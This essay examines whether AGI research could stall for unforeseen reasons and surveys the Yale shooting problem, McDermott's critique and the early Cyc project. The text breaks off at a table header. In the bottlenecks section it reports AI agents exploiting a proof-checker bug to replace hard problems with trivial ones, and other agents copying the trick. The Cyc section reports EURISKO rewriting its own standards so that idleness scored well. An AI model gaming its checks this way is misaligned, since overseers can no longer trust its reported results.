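# Unforeseen contradictions and unexplained failures as reasons AGI research might stall

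## The argument that AGI research could stall for reasons nobody foresaw

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Many of the largest AI companies hope to build one within the next decade. People who doubt they will succeed usually point to known obstacles, such as a shortage of training text or the cost of computing power. A less common argument is that obstacles nobody has described yet could halt the research for years. The theory behind AGI might turn out to contradict itself, or the systems might fail for reasons their operators cannot find.

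As of December 2026, AI systems have proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. *From AGI to ASI*, a survey for Google DeepMind by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), collects these results. The field is progressing rapidly today, and a stall would interrupt that progress.

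### The steps of the argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Ambitious research programmes have stopped for reasons that were on nobody's list beforehand.
2. AGI research is an ambitious research programme of the same sort.
3. A list of known obstacles therefore understates the chance that AGI research will stall.

A research programme is a sustained effort built on one central idea, such as writing common sense down in logic or training ever larger neural networks. A programme stalls when progress towards its main goal stops for several years.

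AI programmes have stopped before. Ted Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, counts several booms and busts in the past 75 years, and compares the present boom in language models with the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. He writes that the busts hit research funding as well as commercial investment. This history supports only half of the first premise, which is also about whether the reasons were foreseen. A programme can collapse for a reason that its critics had repeated for years, and a good list of possible reasons would then have included it. Testing the premise requires checking what people expected at the time in each case.

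The second premise depends on how closely AGI research resembles its predecessors. It has far more money, staff and computing power than they had. It also has several routes to pursue. Genewein and colleagues describe four from AGI to superintelligence (larger scale, new paradigms, collectives of many AI agents, and AI that improves AI), and work on all four can go on at once. A contradiction that blocked one route might leave the others open. But the leading systems share most of their design. Nearly all are transformers, a type of large neural network, which developers train first on human-made data and then tune in further stages. A deep flaw in that shared design would affect almost every laboratory at the same time.

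The conclusion follows only in a weak form, as a little probability makes clear. Let L be the event that an obstacle on the list causes a stall, and U the event that an unlisted obstacle causes one. Then

P(stall) = P(L) + P(U and not L).

The last term cannot be negative, so a forecaster who reports only P(L) understates the chance of a stall whenever that term is above zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the listed obstacles have a 20% chance of causing a stall, and that unlisted ones have a 5% chance of causing one if the listed ones do not. The total is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 24%. The premises don't determine the 5%. To choose this catch-all probability, the share reserved for whatever is missing from the list, a forecaster needs something like a base rate of how often unlisted obstacles caused stalls in comparable past cases. The forecaster may also have overrated the listed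 obstacles, in which case 20% is already too high and omitting the unlisted ones partly corrects the mistake.

### Contradictions and unexplained failures

A named obstacle is a possible barrier that someone has already described, while an unnamed obstacle, or "unknown unknown", is a barrier that nobody has yet described. Internal contradictions and unexplained failures are two ways an unnamed obstacle could show up.

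An internal contradiction is a conflict within a research programme's own theory, and it can take three forms. The first is formal inconsistency. If a database contains the statements that all birds fly and that penguins are birds that do not fly, classical logic allows a program to derive any statement from it. The second is a theorem that rules out the goal. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, which rules out a self-improving machine that can prove the worth of every good change to its own code. The third is a method that produces the opposite of what its builders wanted. For example, developers who repeatedly train a model on its own unfiltered output, hoping to improve it, can make it worse.

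None of these problems would necessarily stall AGI research. Even if a theorem rules out a perfect version of the goal, a useful approximation may still be possible. Researchers can also avoid some of the damage from self-generated data, since Genewein and colleagues cite several successful attempts to train on such data after selecting or improving it. Whether a contradiction stalls a research programme depends on how much of the programme's purpose can still be achieved once the contradiction is resolved.

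An unexplained failure is one whose cause the system's operators cannot identify when it happens, though they may find a simple explanation years later. In present-day AI, such failures can appear during pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, when it learns to predict text. Pretraining long used more computing power than any other stage, though Genewein and colleagues report that later stages have begun to match and overtake it. Engineers track the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data, where lower is better. They plan large runs with scaling laws, empirical formulas that predict the loss from the amount of computing power, data and model size. If the loss rises when the formula predicts a fall, the engineers know that something is wrong but not what. Scaling laws are curves fitted to past results, and there is no agreed theory of why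 they hold, so engineers cannot use them to predict where they will stop holding.

### Possible, likely, unpredictable

People who make this argument tend to conflate three claims that need very different support: that an obstacle nobody has identified could stall AGI research, that such a stall is likely, and that it cannot be predicted.

Showing that AGI research could stall for reasons nobody foresaw takes hardly any evidence. Nobody has proved that the theory behind it is free of contradictions, and one clear historical case would be enough to show that research programmes do stall in this way. To show that a stall is likely, we would also need a base rate and some reason to think that AGI research belongs with the programmes that stopped rather than with the many that ran into trouble and recovered.

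The claim about prediction may mean that nobody can say what the obstacle will be, which is true by definition of an unnamed obstacle. It may also mean that nobody can say how likely such an obstacle is, but this does not follow. A life insurer can estimate fairly well how many of its customers will die this year without knowing which ones. The stronger reading would also undercut the claim that a stall is likely, since that claim is itself a prediction. A historian can establish that nobody predicted an obstacle by reading what people wrote at the time, but showing that nobody could have predicted it requires showing that the evidence then available did not point to it.

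Remedies are also hard to foresee. Genewein and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to predict true paradigm shifts in AI, such as a wholly new architecture or training procedure. They expect these shifts to come mostly when researchers hit the ceiling of the current approach. If so, a forecaster who allows for unforeseen obstacles should also allow for unforeseen solutions, and lower the estimate for a stall of several years.

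Kokotajlo (2020), in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, distinguishes two ways of coping with unforeseen developments before AGI. One is to reason in general terms that should hold whatever happens. The other is to brainstorm particular developments and check one's reasoning against the list. He uses the second method, as does most writing on obstacles to AGI. The argument that research could stall for unforeseen reasons is essentially an objection that this method misses obstacles nobody has thought of.

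### Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction author who taught mathematics and computer science, gave the fullest early picture of such a stall, though he did not expect one. He popularised the idea of the technological Singularity, in which people create, or become, beings who surpass humans in every intellectual respect, and nobody can foresee beforehand what follows. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described what the world might look like if the Singularity never came. His explanation was that "we never figure out how to 'do the software'", and he called the resulting period the Age of Failed Dreams.

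The symptoms Vinge describes form a causal chain. Software projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly. Some fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it, and their sponsors have to abandon them. Large automation projects fail in ways that human-run systems do not; his example is a bug in a fully automatic air-traffic system that brings a dozen aircraft to the same point at the same moment. Buyers lose interest in advanced hardware that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow their improvements. Moore's law, the long exponential growth in computing power, then fails even though no physical limit is in sight. Basic research in materials science also stagnates, partly for lack of new generations of computers, while simple and regular hardware such as data storage keeps improving the longest. By the end, most people are not surprised that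 strong AI has failed to appear.

The Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk links the scenario to failures of the time, when enormous software projects had not worked at bodies such as the FBI, the US tax service and air traffic control. But those were failures of ordinary software engineering, and they are weak evidence about AI research, where a failed project can still teach its builders something.

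Vinge described several different reasons that hardware progress could level off. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) considered the possibility that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, which might have left the machines of the day ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further progress required. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) offered a scenario called "Legacy Software Forever", in which hardware progress levels off because either hardware engineers run out of inventiveness or programmers cannot manage complexity above a certain limit. Vinge recommended in 2005 that forecasters watch for symptoms, which they can do without knowing the cause, but admitted that no set of scenarios covers "the space of all surprises".

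By that test, the present looks nothing like an Age of Failed Dreams. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on computing hardware has grown roughly 2.5 times a year over the past decade, the opposite of what Vinge told his listeners to look for. This offers limited reassurance, because in Vinge's account demand falls only after the software has failed. Heavy investment shows that investors have not noticed a failure, but it does not rule out a later one.

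Vinge claimed only that the scenario was plausible. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2007 he still considered it the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

### Machines that halt

In another version of the argument, the AI itself halts. Turchin (2015), in *A Map: AGI Failures Modes and Levels*, arranged the ways an AI could go wrong by stage of development, from before it starts improving itself until after it has taken over the world. Some of the late failures are systems that stop because of technical faults or what Turchin called "philosophical" problems. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, also sort catastrophes by stage.

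One of Turchin's favourite examples starts from the premise that facts alone don't imply anything about what one ought to do. Humans have pain, instinct and emotion to give them goals anyway. An AI able to read and rewrite its own code would have no equivalent, might conclude that its goals are arbitrary, and could simplify them until none were left. In another example, the AI becomes so capable that it finishes every task it has and stops. Turchin gives the obvious objection that many goals take infinite time to carry out, and he describes one of his illustrations as simplistic. He also mentions a mathematical obstacle, which follows from Löb's theorem in logic.

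A machine halting would not by itself stall AGI research, because engineers can restart the machine, inspect it and change the design. Research would stall only if every design capable enough to count as AGI halted and nobody could repair the fault. *60+ Possible Futures*, a list of scenarios on the forum LessWrong, includes a similar case in which people build AGI several times, and each time the system passes a certain level of intelligence, its processors melt and its source code disappears. In another entry, AGI proves theoretically impossible "for some reason or another". This entry shows the problem with proposing an unnamed obstacle, which is that no observation short of building AGI would count against it.

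### The obstacles already on the list

The DeepMind survey by Genewein and colleagues is more concrete than these scenarios. It lists seven bottlenecks that could slow or stop progress from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system more capable than large human organisations. Several of them could also hold up progress towards AGI.

| Bottleneck | How it could hold back progress | What might counter it |
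|---|---|---|
| Data wall | High-quality training data runs short | Synthetic data, simulations, methods that need less data |
| Economic and natural resources | Money, chips and energy cannot keep pace with demand | Income from AI, greater efficiency, new infrastructure |
| Insufficient neural paradigm | Large pretrained networks cannot reach AGI, even with additions | Extensions of the paradigm, or a new one |
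| Harder research | Each further advance takes more effort | AI systems that do research |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Learning by interaction with the world, large groups of AIs |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can measure general ability beyond the human level quickly enough | AI help in building and running tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, public backlash or regulation cap progress | Economic and military competition |

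They call the list non-exhaustive, and they do not know whether even the obstacles on it would stall progress for years or only slow it down.

Some entries also contain possible contradictions of the current approach. Under the heading of the neural paradigm, Genewein and colleagues suggest that vulnerability to prompt injection, in which hostile text takes control of a model, may be unavoidable for any optimal predictor trained on certain kinds of changing data. If that is right, better training of the same kind would not remove the weakness. They add that newer models have so far been less prone to this and similar faults. The evaluation problem also has a contradictory side. In one experiment they describe, stronger optimisation produced worse mathematics. A group of AI agents was trying to prove hard mathematical conjectures when one found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let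 it swap a problem for a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, although some protested and tried to alert the organisers.

The most common remedies in the right-hand column are general: more research, greater efficiency, and help from AI itself. They would also apply to an unforeseen problem once somebody had noticed it. According to the survey, keeping up Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, but at recent rates of growth in effective computing power, a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. This is a strong answer to a problem that more effort can solve, but a weaker one when the cause of a failure is unknown, because a thousand researchers can share a mistaken assumption as easily as ten can.

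### The case against a technical plateau

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne most directly challenge the idea that AGI research could stall. In *AI Survival Stories*, they define a technical plateau as a future in which scientific barriers prevent AI systems from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival. They doubt that this will happen, given the talent and money now going into AI and the speed of its recent progress.

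Cappelen and colleagues first consider an argument, discussed by David Chalmers, that intelligence may be a bundle of separate abilities with no common scale. "More intelligent than a human" would then have no clear meaning, and the goal of superintelligence would contain an internal contradiction. In reply, they cite Nick Bostrom's observation that one can at least make sense of a mind that thinks as humans do but a trillion times faster. They then give three reasons against a plateau. First, AI systems of roughly human ability could improve their successors, with each improvement speeding up the next. Second, superintelligence may be unnecessary, since millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy would be dangerous enough. Third, there is evidence that AGI is on its way, because scaling laws have predicted many of the gains in language models, and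 larger models have acquired new abilities.

Those who expect a plateau reply that planning will never come from scaling alone, or that human-written data will run out and synthetic data will not replace it. Both replies concern named obstacles, as do most of the reasons on the other side. Talent and money are good evidence that researchers will solve the problems they can see. For a problem they cannot see, the evidence is recent progress. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a programme that later stalls also has a run of successes behind it, as Senator's expert systems did before their bust.

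Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne work through sample calculations for imaginary people of different temperaments, who put the probability of a plateau anywhere from 5% to 90%. The range illustrates how far opinions can differ, and none of the figures is based on a count of past cases.

Their time frame explains much of their confidence. They ask about the next few thousand years, and they set aside the worries about planning and data partly because these seem to matter over decades rather than millennia. An obstacle that held up AGI research from 2030 to 2045 would be a serious stall for everyone working on it, but it would barely weaken their case against a technical plateau.

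## Logic-based AI and the Yale shooting problem, 1986

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, spent much of his career on a plan to give computers common sense through mathematical logic. People would write down what everyone knows about the world as axioms, and programs would deduce from them what to do. In the mid-1980s two researchers at Yale showed that the logics designed for this purpose could not predict that a man shot with a loaded gun would die. Others fixed the problem within months, but one of the leading contributors still abandoned the plan, and only a minority of AI researchers went on to make logic their main approach.

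### Common sense as axioms

McCarthy first proposed the plan around 1960, as a program called the advice taker. Its users would improve its behaviour simply by telling it facts, with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. In *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), McCarthy explained that he still preferred sentences to program code because the same fact can serve many purposes, including some that the person who supplied it never considered. His ultimate aim was a database of general facts about the world that any program could use, which he described in 1987 as "still a goal".

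According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy held that researchers had to understand a reasoning problem before they could program a solution, and that the way to understand it was to write it out in logic. The plan did not require every intelligent program to run on logic. One of his first test problems was how to get from home to the airport.

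In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes published the situation calculus, the notation that most later work used. A situation is a state of the world, and an event turns one situation into another. Holds(f, s) means that fact f is true in situation s, and Result(e, s) is the situation that follows when event e happens in s. Hayes later called for an all-out effort to write common-sense knowledge in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". Drew McDermott recalled in *A critique of pure reason* (1987) that this call inspired a small community of researchers.

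### The frame problem and nonmonotonic logic

Suppose John wakes up and then eats breakfast. A program whose only axiom is that waking up makes a person awake cannot deduce that John is still awake after breakfast. Someone has to add that eating breakfast leaves a person awake, and that it leaves the house standing and the car in the garage. McCarthy and Hayes called such statements frame axioms, and the need to write so many of them is the frame problem. With 100 kinds of event and 1,000 kinds of fact, there could be almost 100,000 frame axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can solve the purely logical problem this way, even in quite complex cases. But the work is tedious, and some of the axioms will occasionally be false, since people sometimes fall asleep after breakfast.

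A single rule, that facts persist unless something changes them, would be much easier to state. Classical logic cannot express "unless" in this sense because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. In everyday reasoning, new information can overturn a conclusion. In McCarthy's example, you know that a man owns a car and conclude that you could ask him for a ride, but you withdraw the conclusion when you learn that the car is being repaired.

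Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, had listed this inflexibility among his objections to logic in 1974. In 1980 three groups responded with nonmonotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. McCarthy devised circumscription, Raymond Reiter devised default logic, and McDermott and Jon Doyle devised a version with a special symbol for "consistent with what is known". In 1982 Minsky still told the American Association for Artificial Intelligence that logic, including the nonmonotonic kind, did not suit common sense, and McCarthy began *A Bird Can Fly* (1982) as a reply.

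Circumscription is the easiest of the three to describe. A model of a set of axioms is a possible state of affairs in which all of them are true. In classical logic, a conclusion follows if it is true in every model. In circumscription, it only has to be true in every minimal model. A model is minimal if no other model has only some of its abnormalities and is otherwise the same. McCarthy illustrated this with a boat for crossing a river. Nobody can list everything that might prevent the crossing (he mentions a fence down the middle of the river), so the program assumes there are no obstacles except those it has been told about.

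To apply this to the frame problem, McCarthy added a predicate Ab, for "abnormal". Ab(f, e, s) means that something about event e in situation s stops fact f from continuing to hold. Under a single persistence rule, every fact continues to hold after every event unless the combination is abnormal, and circumscription minimizes the abnormalities.

### The Yale shooting problem

Researchers had long assumed that this solution worked. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), Hanks and McDermott tested it on about the simplest story they could devise. McDermott had helped to invent one of the three logics and had published his own treatment of persistence in *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* (1982).

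In the story, someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and fires it at a living person. Hanks and McDermott needed four axioms, which apply to every fact f, event e and situation s:

1. Holds(alive, S0)
2. Holds(loaded, Result(load, s))
3. If Holds(loaded, s), then Holds(dead, Result(shoot, s)) and Ab(alive, shoot, s)
4. If Holds(f, s) and not Ab(f, e, s), then Holds(f, Result(e, s))

The victim is alive at the start, and loading always produces a loaded gun. A shot from a loaded gun ends the victim's life, which is an exception to the persistence rule, Axiom 4. No axiom covers waiting, because nothing of interest happens during the wait.

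The story has three more situations: S1 = Result(load, S0), S2 = Result(wait, S1) and S3 = Result(shoot, S2). The problem is to determine what is true at S3.

Reasoning forwards in time gives the intended answer. Nothing in the axioms makes loading a gun abnormal for a living person, so we assume it is normal, and the victim is alive at S1. We also assume that waiting is normal for everything, so at S2 the victim is still alive and the gun is still loaded. By Axiom 3, he is then dead at S3. This model contains one abnormality, Ab(alive, shoot, S2).

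A second model comes from working backwards from the assumption that the shot is normal, so that Ab(alive, shoot, S2) is false. Axiom 3 then implies that the gun was not loaded at S2, although it was loaded at S1 by Axiom 2. Axiom 4 allows this change only if the wait was abnormal for the gun, so Ab(loaded, wait, S1) must be true. The gun somehow became unloaded during the wait, and the victim survives. This model also contains one abnormality.

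| | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | Alive | Alive |
| S1, after loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun unloaded |
| S3, after shooting | Dead, gun loaded | Alive, gun unloaded |
| The one abnormality | Life ends at the shot | The gun unloads during the wait |

Both models are minimal. If the gun is loaded at S2, Axiom 3 requires the abnormality at the shot, and if it is not, Axiom 4 requires the one at the wait. Every model therefore contains at least one of these abnormalities, so a model that contains only one cannot be reduced further. Counting abnormalities does not favor either model, because each has one. Circumscription accepts only what is true in all minimal models, so a program using it can conclude that the victim is alive or dead at S3, but not which.

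People easily pick the intended model because they follow events in order, and nothing happens during the wait that could unload a gun. Circumscription ignores the order of events and checks only whether one model's set of abnormalities contains the other's. Neither {shot} nor {wait} contains the other, so it doesn't favor either model.

The result surprised Hanks and McDermott. Researchers already knew of cases with several minimal models, but those arose from conflicting rules. In the standard example, Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, it should not be possible to conclude from these rules whether Nixon was a pacifist. The shooting story has only one default rule, and everyone agrees on the right answer. Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in default logic and in McDermott's own logic, and also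 when they replaced the situation calculus with another representation of time. Their paper won a best-paper award at the 1986 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and a revised version appeared as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987).

McCarthy introduced the persistence rule so that facts would stay true when nothing happened to them, but under that rule a loaded gun may become unloaded while nothing happens. The method therefore contradicts its purpose, although the axioms are formally consistent, since they have models.

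### A similar example in the blocks world

Vladimir Lifschitz, who worked with McCarthy at Stanford, came across the same kind of fault in the blocks world, a toy domain in which a robot stacks blocks on a table. McCarthy described the example in *Logic in AI* (1986). Action a1 puts block A on block B, and action a2 then tries to put B on C. A block with something on top of it cannot move, so the success of a1 makes a2 fail. Writing ab1 and ab2 for whatever might go wrong with each action, the axioms are:

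- If not ab1, then a1.
- If a1, then not a2.
- If not ab2, then a2.

In one minimal model, a1 succeeds and blocks a2, as expected. In the other, a1 fails for no reason and a2 succeeds.

This example shows the cause of the problem more clearly than the gun example does. "If a1, then not a2" is logically equivalent to "not both a1 and a2", so swapping the labels 1 and 2 leaves the axioms unchanged. Every model in which a1 succeeds therefore has a mirror image in which a2 succeeds. As McCarthy noted, no method based only on the models of these axioms can prefer the right one. The axioms omit the fact that the first action prevents the second.

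Lifschitz had his example by January 1986, when McCarthy mentioned it in a letter to the Yale researchers. So Lifschitz and the Yale researchers found the fault at around the same time, about five years after the three logics appeared. Nobody had predicted it, although anyone who wrote out four axioms and looked for their minimal models could have found it. Hanks and McDermott attributed the delay to a division of labour. Logicians studied the formal properties of the new systems, while people who built programs used default rules informally and hoped the theory would eventually support them. Very few checked whether the logics gave the right answers on practical problems.

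### McDermott's critique and the replies

McDermott's *A critique of pure reason* addressed much more than the shooting problem. He argued that the case for logic depended on the unstated premise that much of thinking is deduction or something close to it, and that this premise is false. He examined six defences of the programme and found them all inadequate. They included the claims that logic is a useful idealisation of thought, that the success of logic programming languages supports the approach, and that nonmonotonic logic would supply what deduction lacks.

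McCarthy had already objected to the Yale researchers' pessimism in his letter, *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), because he thought they had drawn very general conclusions from very little evidence. He wrote that to show logic could not do the job, they would have to find a general property of the required reasoning that every logical system lacks. He added that this had happened once before, when researchers realised that common sense is nonmonotonic and that everything then regarded as logic was monotonic. His reply is partly fair, but his own example shows that a single kind of case can reveal such a property.

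When McDermott's critique circulated, McCarthy called it a "recantation" by a prominent advocate of logic and said that he was not discouraged. He replied to the defences one by one in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). By then his group had two new formalisms that gave the right answer about the shooting, and he expected McDermott to find other puzzles that would take longer. He conceded that some reasoning, such as working out why a soda cup is empty (one of McDermott's examples), takes more than deduction, but he insisted that deduction was an essential part of it. He also called logic "the only game in town" and bet that anyone who devised a rival language for general common-sense knowledge would end up reintroducing most of logic.

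The journal *Computational Intelligence* published the critique in 1987 with commentaries. The friendliest was *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, in which McDermott's former collaborator Doyle (1987) largely agreed that most reasoning is not deductive. Doyle argued that a set of beliefs has endless consequences, most of them useless, and that which ones are worth drawing depends on what the reasoner wants. Two agents with the same beliefs could therefore be intelligent or stupid depending on their motives. But he disagreed with McDermott's conclusion that researchers could only start programming and see what worked. He thought they could still write down what a program should know, prefer and plan before building it. In *On McDermott's First Critique*, Israel (1987) compared critics who reject their own former views to former Communists who become fiercer anti-Communists than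 born conservatives, though he thought McDermott was too reasonable to fit the comparison.

Others complained that McDermott had been too gentle. In *Searching Beyond Reason* (1987), Bobrow and Stefik likened him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus and wants someone to find a flaw in the reasoning. Carl Hewitt's objection has more substance. His *Metacritique of McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) argued that all six defences concerned the gaps in deduction, whereas the deeper trouble was conflict between beliefs. For example, one respectable theory of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant implies that it is safe on a given day, another implies that it is not, and deduction cannot settle the matter. People settle it by debate and negotiation. Donald Perlis reached a related conclusion formally, showing that under certain natural assumptions a reasoner who relies on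 defaults ends up with inconsistent beliefs. If I believe of each bird I know that it flies, and also that at least one of them does not, each belief may be sensible but they cannot all be true.

### The repairs

The first repairs took the order of time into account. Yoav Shoham, also at Yale, proposed preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This rule selects the intended model, where the abnormality occurs at the shot, over the unintended one, where it occurs earlier, at the wait. Lifschitz's first repair, pointwise circumscription, let whoever wrote the axioms specify the order in which to minimise abnormalities, which could be chronological.

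Neither repair was fully satisfactory. McCarthy observed that people sometimes reason about the past from the present. If a car parked in the evening is missing in the morning, a rule that postpones every abnormality implies that the thief came at the last possible moment. Hanks and McDermott had a more basic objection. Circumscription had been attractive because it seemed to offer one simple addition to logic that would work for any subject. Now people first had to decide which conclusions they wanted and then find an ordering that produced them, so the ordering determined the conclusions and the logic was only a notation for it. Loui later tried to rebut their evaluation.

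Lifschitz's second repair removed the need for a time order by stating causes explicitly. McCarthy reproduced it in *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence*. Here the gun starts unloaded and firing it also empties it. The effects of actions are:

- Causes(load, loaded, true)
- Causes(shoot, loaded, false)
- Causes(shoot, alive, false)

A further axiom makes a loaded gun a precondition for a successful shot. Two general laws complete the theory. If a successful action causes a fact to become true or false, the fact takes that value in the next situation. If no successful action affects the fact, it keeps its old value. Circumscription now minimises the list of causes and preconditions instead of the list of abnormal events.

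In the original version, an abnormality at the wait made the one at the shot unnecessary, so the two were alternatives. Lifschitz's version works because "shooting causes death" is an axiom and stays on the list of causes whatever happens in the story. Adding "waiting causes the gun to unload" only makes the list longer. The minimal list contains just the three stated causes, so waiting affects nothing, the gun stays loaded, and the victim dies.

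Reiter published a still simpler repair in 1991, the successor state axiom. It needs one line for each fact:

A fact f holds after action a in situation s if and only if a makes f true in s, or f already holds in s and a does not make it false.

For the two facts in the story, in the version where shooting empties the gun, this becomes:

- Holds(loaded, Result(a, s)) if and only if a = load, or Holds(loaded, s) and a ≠ shoot.
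- Holds(alive, Result(a, s)) if and only if Holds(alive, s), and it is not the case that a = shoot and Holds(loaded, s).

Waiting is neither loading nor shooting, so by the first line the gun stays loaded, and by the second the shot is fatal. This follows by classical deduction, without any minimising. The 1,000 kinds of fact in the earlier example now need 1,000 such axioms, while the old method could need almost 100,000. But because each axiom uses "if and only if", its writer has to know every action that can change the fact.

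Researchers continued to publish solutions for years. Baker and Ginsberg added another response in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*. They remarked that so many had already appeared that it was hard to imagine what one more could contribute.

Some later work dealt with new versions of the same fault, including one about starting a car that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. If the ignition is on and the battery is not dead, the engine runs. It follows that if the ignition is on and the engine is not running, the battery is dead. If this second law is added to one of the formal languages that Lifschitz and Michael Gelfond developed in the 1990s, turning the key can kill a good battery, because the engine was not running before and "not running" persists. As with the gun, one fact persists when it should change, and another changes for no reason. The remedy was again to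 distinguish cause from implication.

### Why the repairs did not restore the programme

Work on the logic of actions continued. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research on formalising common sense gained momentum after 1990, and planning became its most successful application. A narrower field that grew out of the programme prospered, but the programme itself stalled in the sense that it did not reach McCarthy's main goal, a general store of common-sense facts that any program could use.

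The shooting problem alone doesn't adequately explain why McDermott gave up the programme. He already knew of two repairs, proposed by Shoham and Lifschitz, which he and Hanks had discussed in their 1986 paper. Nonmonotonic logic was also only one of the six defences he examined, so even a perfect repair would not have affected the other five or his main objection to deduction. The problem probably mattered more because it showed that even four axioms about a gun could go wrong unnoticed, so nobody could be confident about a set of thousands.

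Hanks and McDermott's complaint that the repairs had lost the original idea explains somewhat more. It is persuasive against the early repairs, where someone had to choose an ordering to fit the problem. It is weaker against Lifschitz's causal axioms, because causation is a general notion that nobody invented for this problem. But people still have to state the causes, and Reiter's axioms require a complete list of them. Such a list leaves out things like McCarthy's fence in the river.

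Lawrence Birnbaum's *Rigor mortis* (1991) blamed the logicians' priorities. He credited them with showing that the content of knowledge matters as much as the procedures that use it. But he argued that they then neglected content in favour of formal questions about deduction and meaning, and left aside reasoning by analogy, from examples and with probabilities. He also objected to how their theory of meaning handles inconsistency. In that theory, a symbol means whatever it stands for in the models of the whole theory. A single contradiction leaves the theory with no models, so one contradictory entry makes a large database meaningless. Birnbaum was a committed opponent, but his objection about inconsistency does not depend on the shooting problem, and none of the repairs answers it.

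Nonmonotonic logic also lost ground to competing methods. In the early 1980s many researchers regarded it as a general method for reasoning under uncertainty, but by the end of the decade they could run programs that calculated with probabilities, which were clearly better for many applications. In the shooting problem, for example, Hanks and McDermott conceded that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to expect an unloaded gun. A persistence rule keeps the gun loaded forever, whereas the probability that it is loaded can decline with time. McCarthy wrote in 1987 that nobody had worked out what the probabilistic sentences should be, but this was soon out of date. He was more open to approaches closer to biology, writing that they might eventually succeed, as neural networks later did, even though most of those tried since the 1950s had "dried up".

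The commercial bust in expert systems came at about the same time, and its effect is hard to separate from those of the other causes. As Senator observed, such busts hurt research funding too. Philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus had also doubted the programme for decades, so the field already had many sceptics when McDermott changed his mind.

Of these explanations, competition and the size of the task have the most support. Better methods for uncertain reasoning arrived within a few years, and the main goal required far more axioms than a toy example could test. McCarthy accepted that Lifschitz's axioms solved the shooting problem, but wrote that it remained to be seen whether anyone could express a large body of common-sense knowledge in this way "without getting other unpleasant surprises". The Cyc project had been trying to write down common sense on that scale since 1984.

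## The Cyc project and its contradictory knowledge base

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to build the general store of common sense that McCarthy had described, which any program could use. Lenat expected the machine to learn the rest by itself once people had typed in enough. As the store grew, its contents began to contradict one another, and Lenat's team found a fix that worked. But the machine never began to learn by itself, and people still disagree about why.

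### Priming the pump

In *Cyc*, a 2025 history of the project, Liu traces the idea to two of Lenat's earlier programs. AM, which he finished in 1976, started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb, rediscovered prime numbers, and then ran out of interesting things to find. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb, but it ran out of discoveries too. On some nights it rewrote its own standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then did nothing until morning. Lenat stopped this by adding a rule that the program could not change, but he found no quick fix for running out of ideas. He decided that people avoid this problem because they can draw analogies from a vast stock of ordinary knowledge, which his programs lacked. The expert systems of the 1980s lacked it too, and one of them diagnosed his rusty car with measles.

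Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explained why a machine could not start acquiring ordinary knowledge by reading. In "The box is in the pen", the pen is an enclosure, while in "The pen is in the box" it is something to write with. Readers can tell because they know roughly how big pens and boxes are. A machine therefore needs common sense to read, and needs to read to acquire common sense without great effort. Lenat's solution was to have people write roughly a million axioms by hand, which he called priming the pump. The machine would then understand enough to gather more knowledge.

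In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to work through a one-volume encyclopedia, recording what each article stated and what its author assumed the reader already knew. They began with the article on coke, the fuel. It did not mention that half a piece of coke is still coke, or that people make coke from coal only because the product is worth more than the ingredients. A desk encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. They estimated that the job would take about 150 person-years at a paragraph a day.

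They also wrote down in advance what would count as trouble. Each new encyclopedia article then required dozens of new common-sense concepts, and they expected the number to fall to about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand. If it did not fall, they would need new ways to organise the knowledge and keep its size manageable. If after a few years they could not represent one article of each of some 400 kinds, they would have to rethink the whole project. This was a good test, but by 1990 the team had turned from the encyclopedia's contents to the unstated knowledge behind them, so the test no longer applied in its original form.

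### Lenat's predictions

Lenat repeatedly predicted when Cyc would need little further help. The predictions below come from the project's papers, including the midterm report *CYC* by Lenat and Guha (1990), and from interviews and talks that Liu collected.

| Year | Prediction | What happened |
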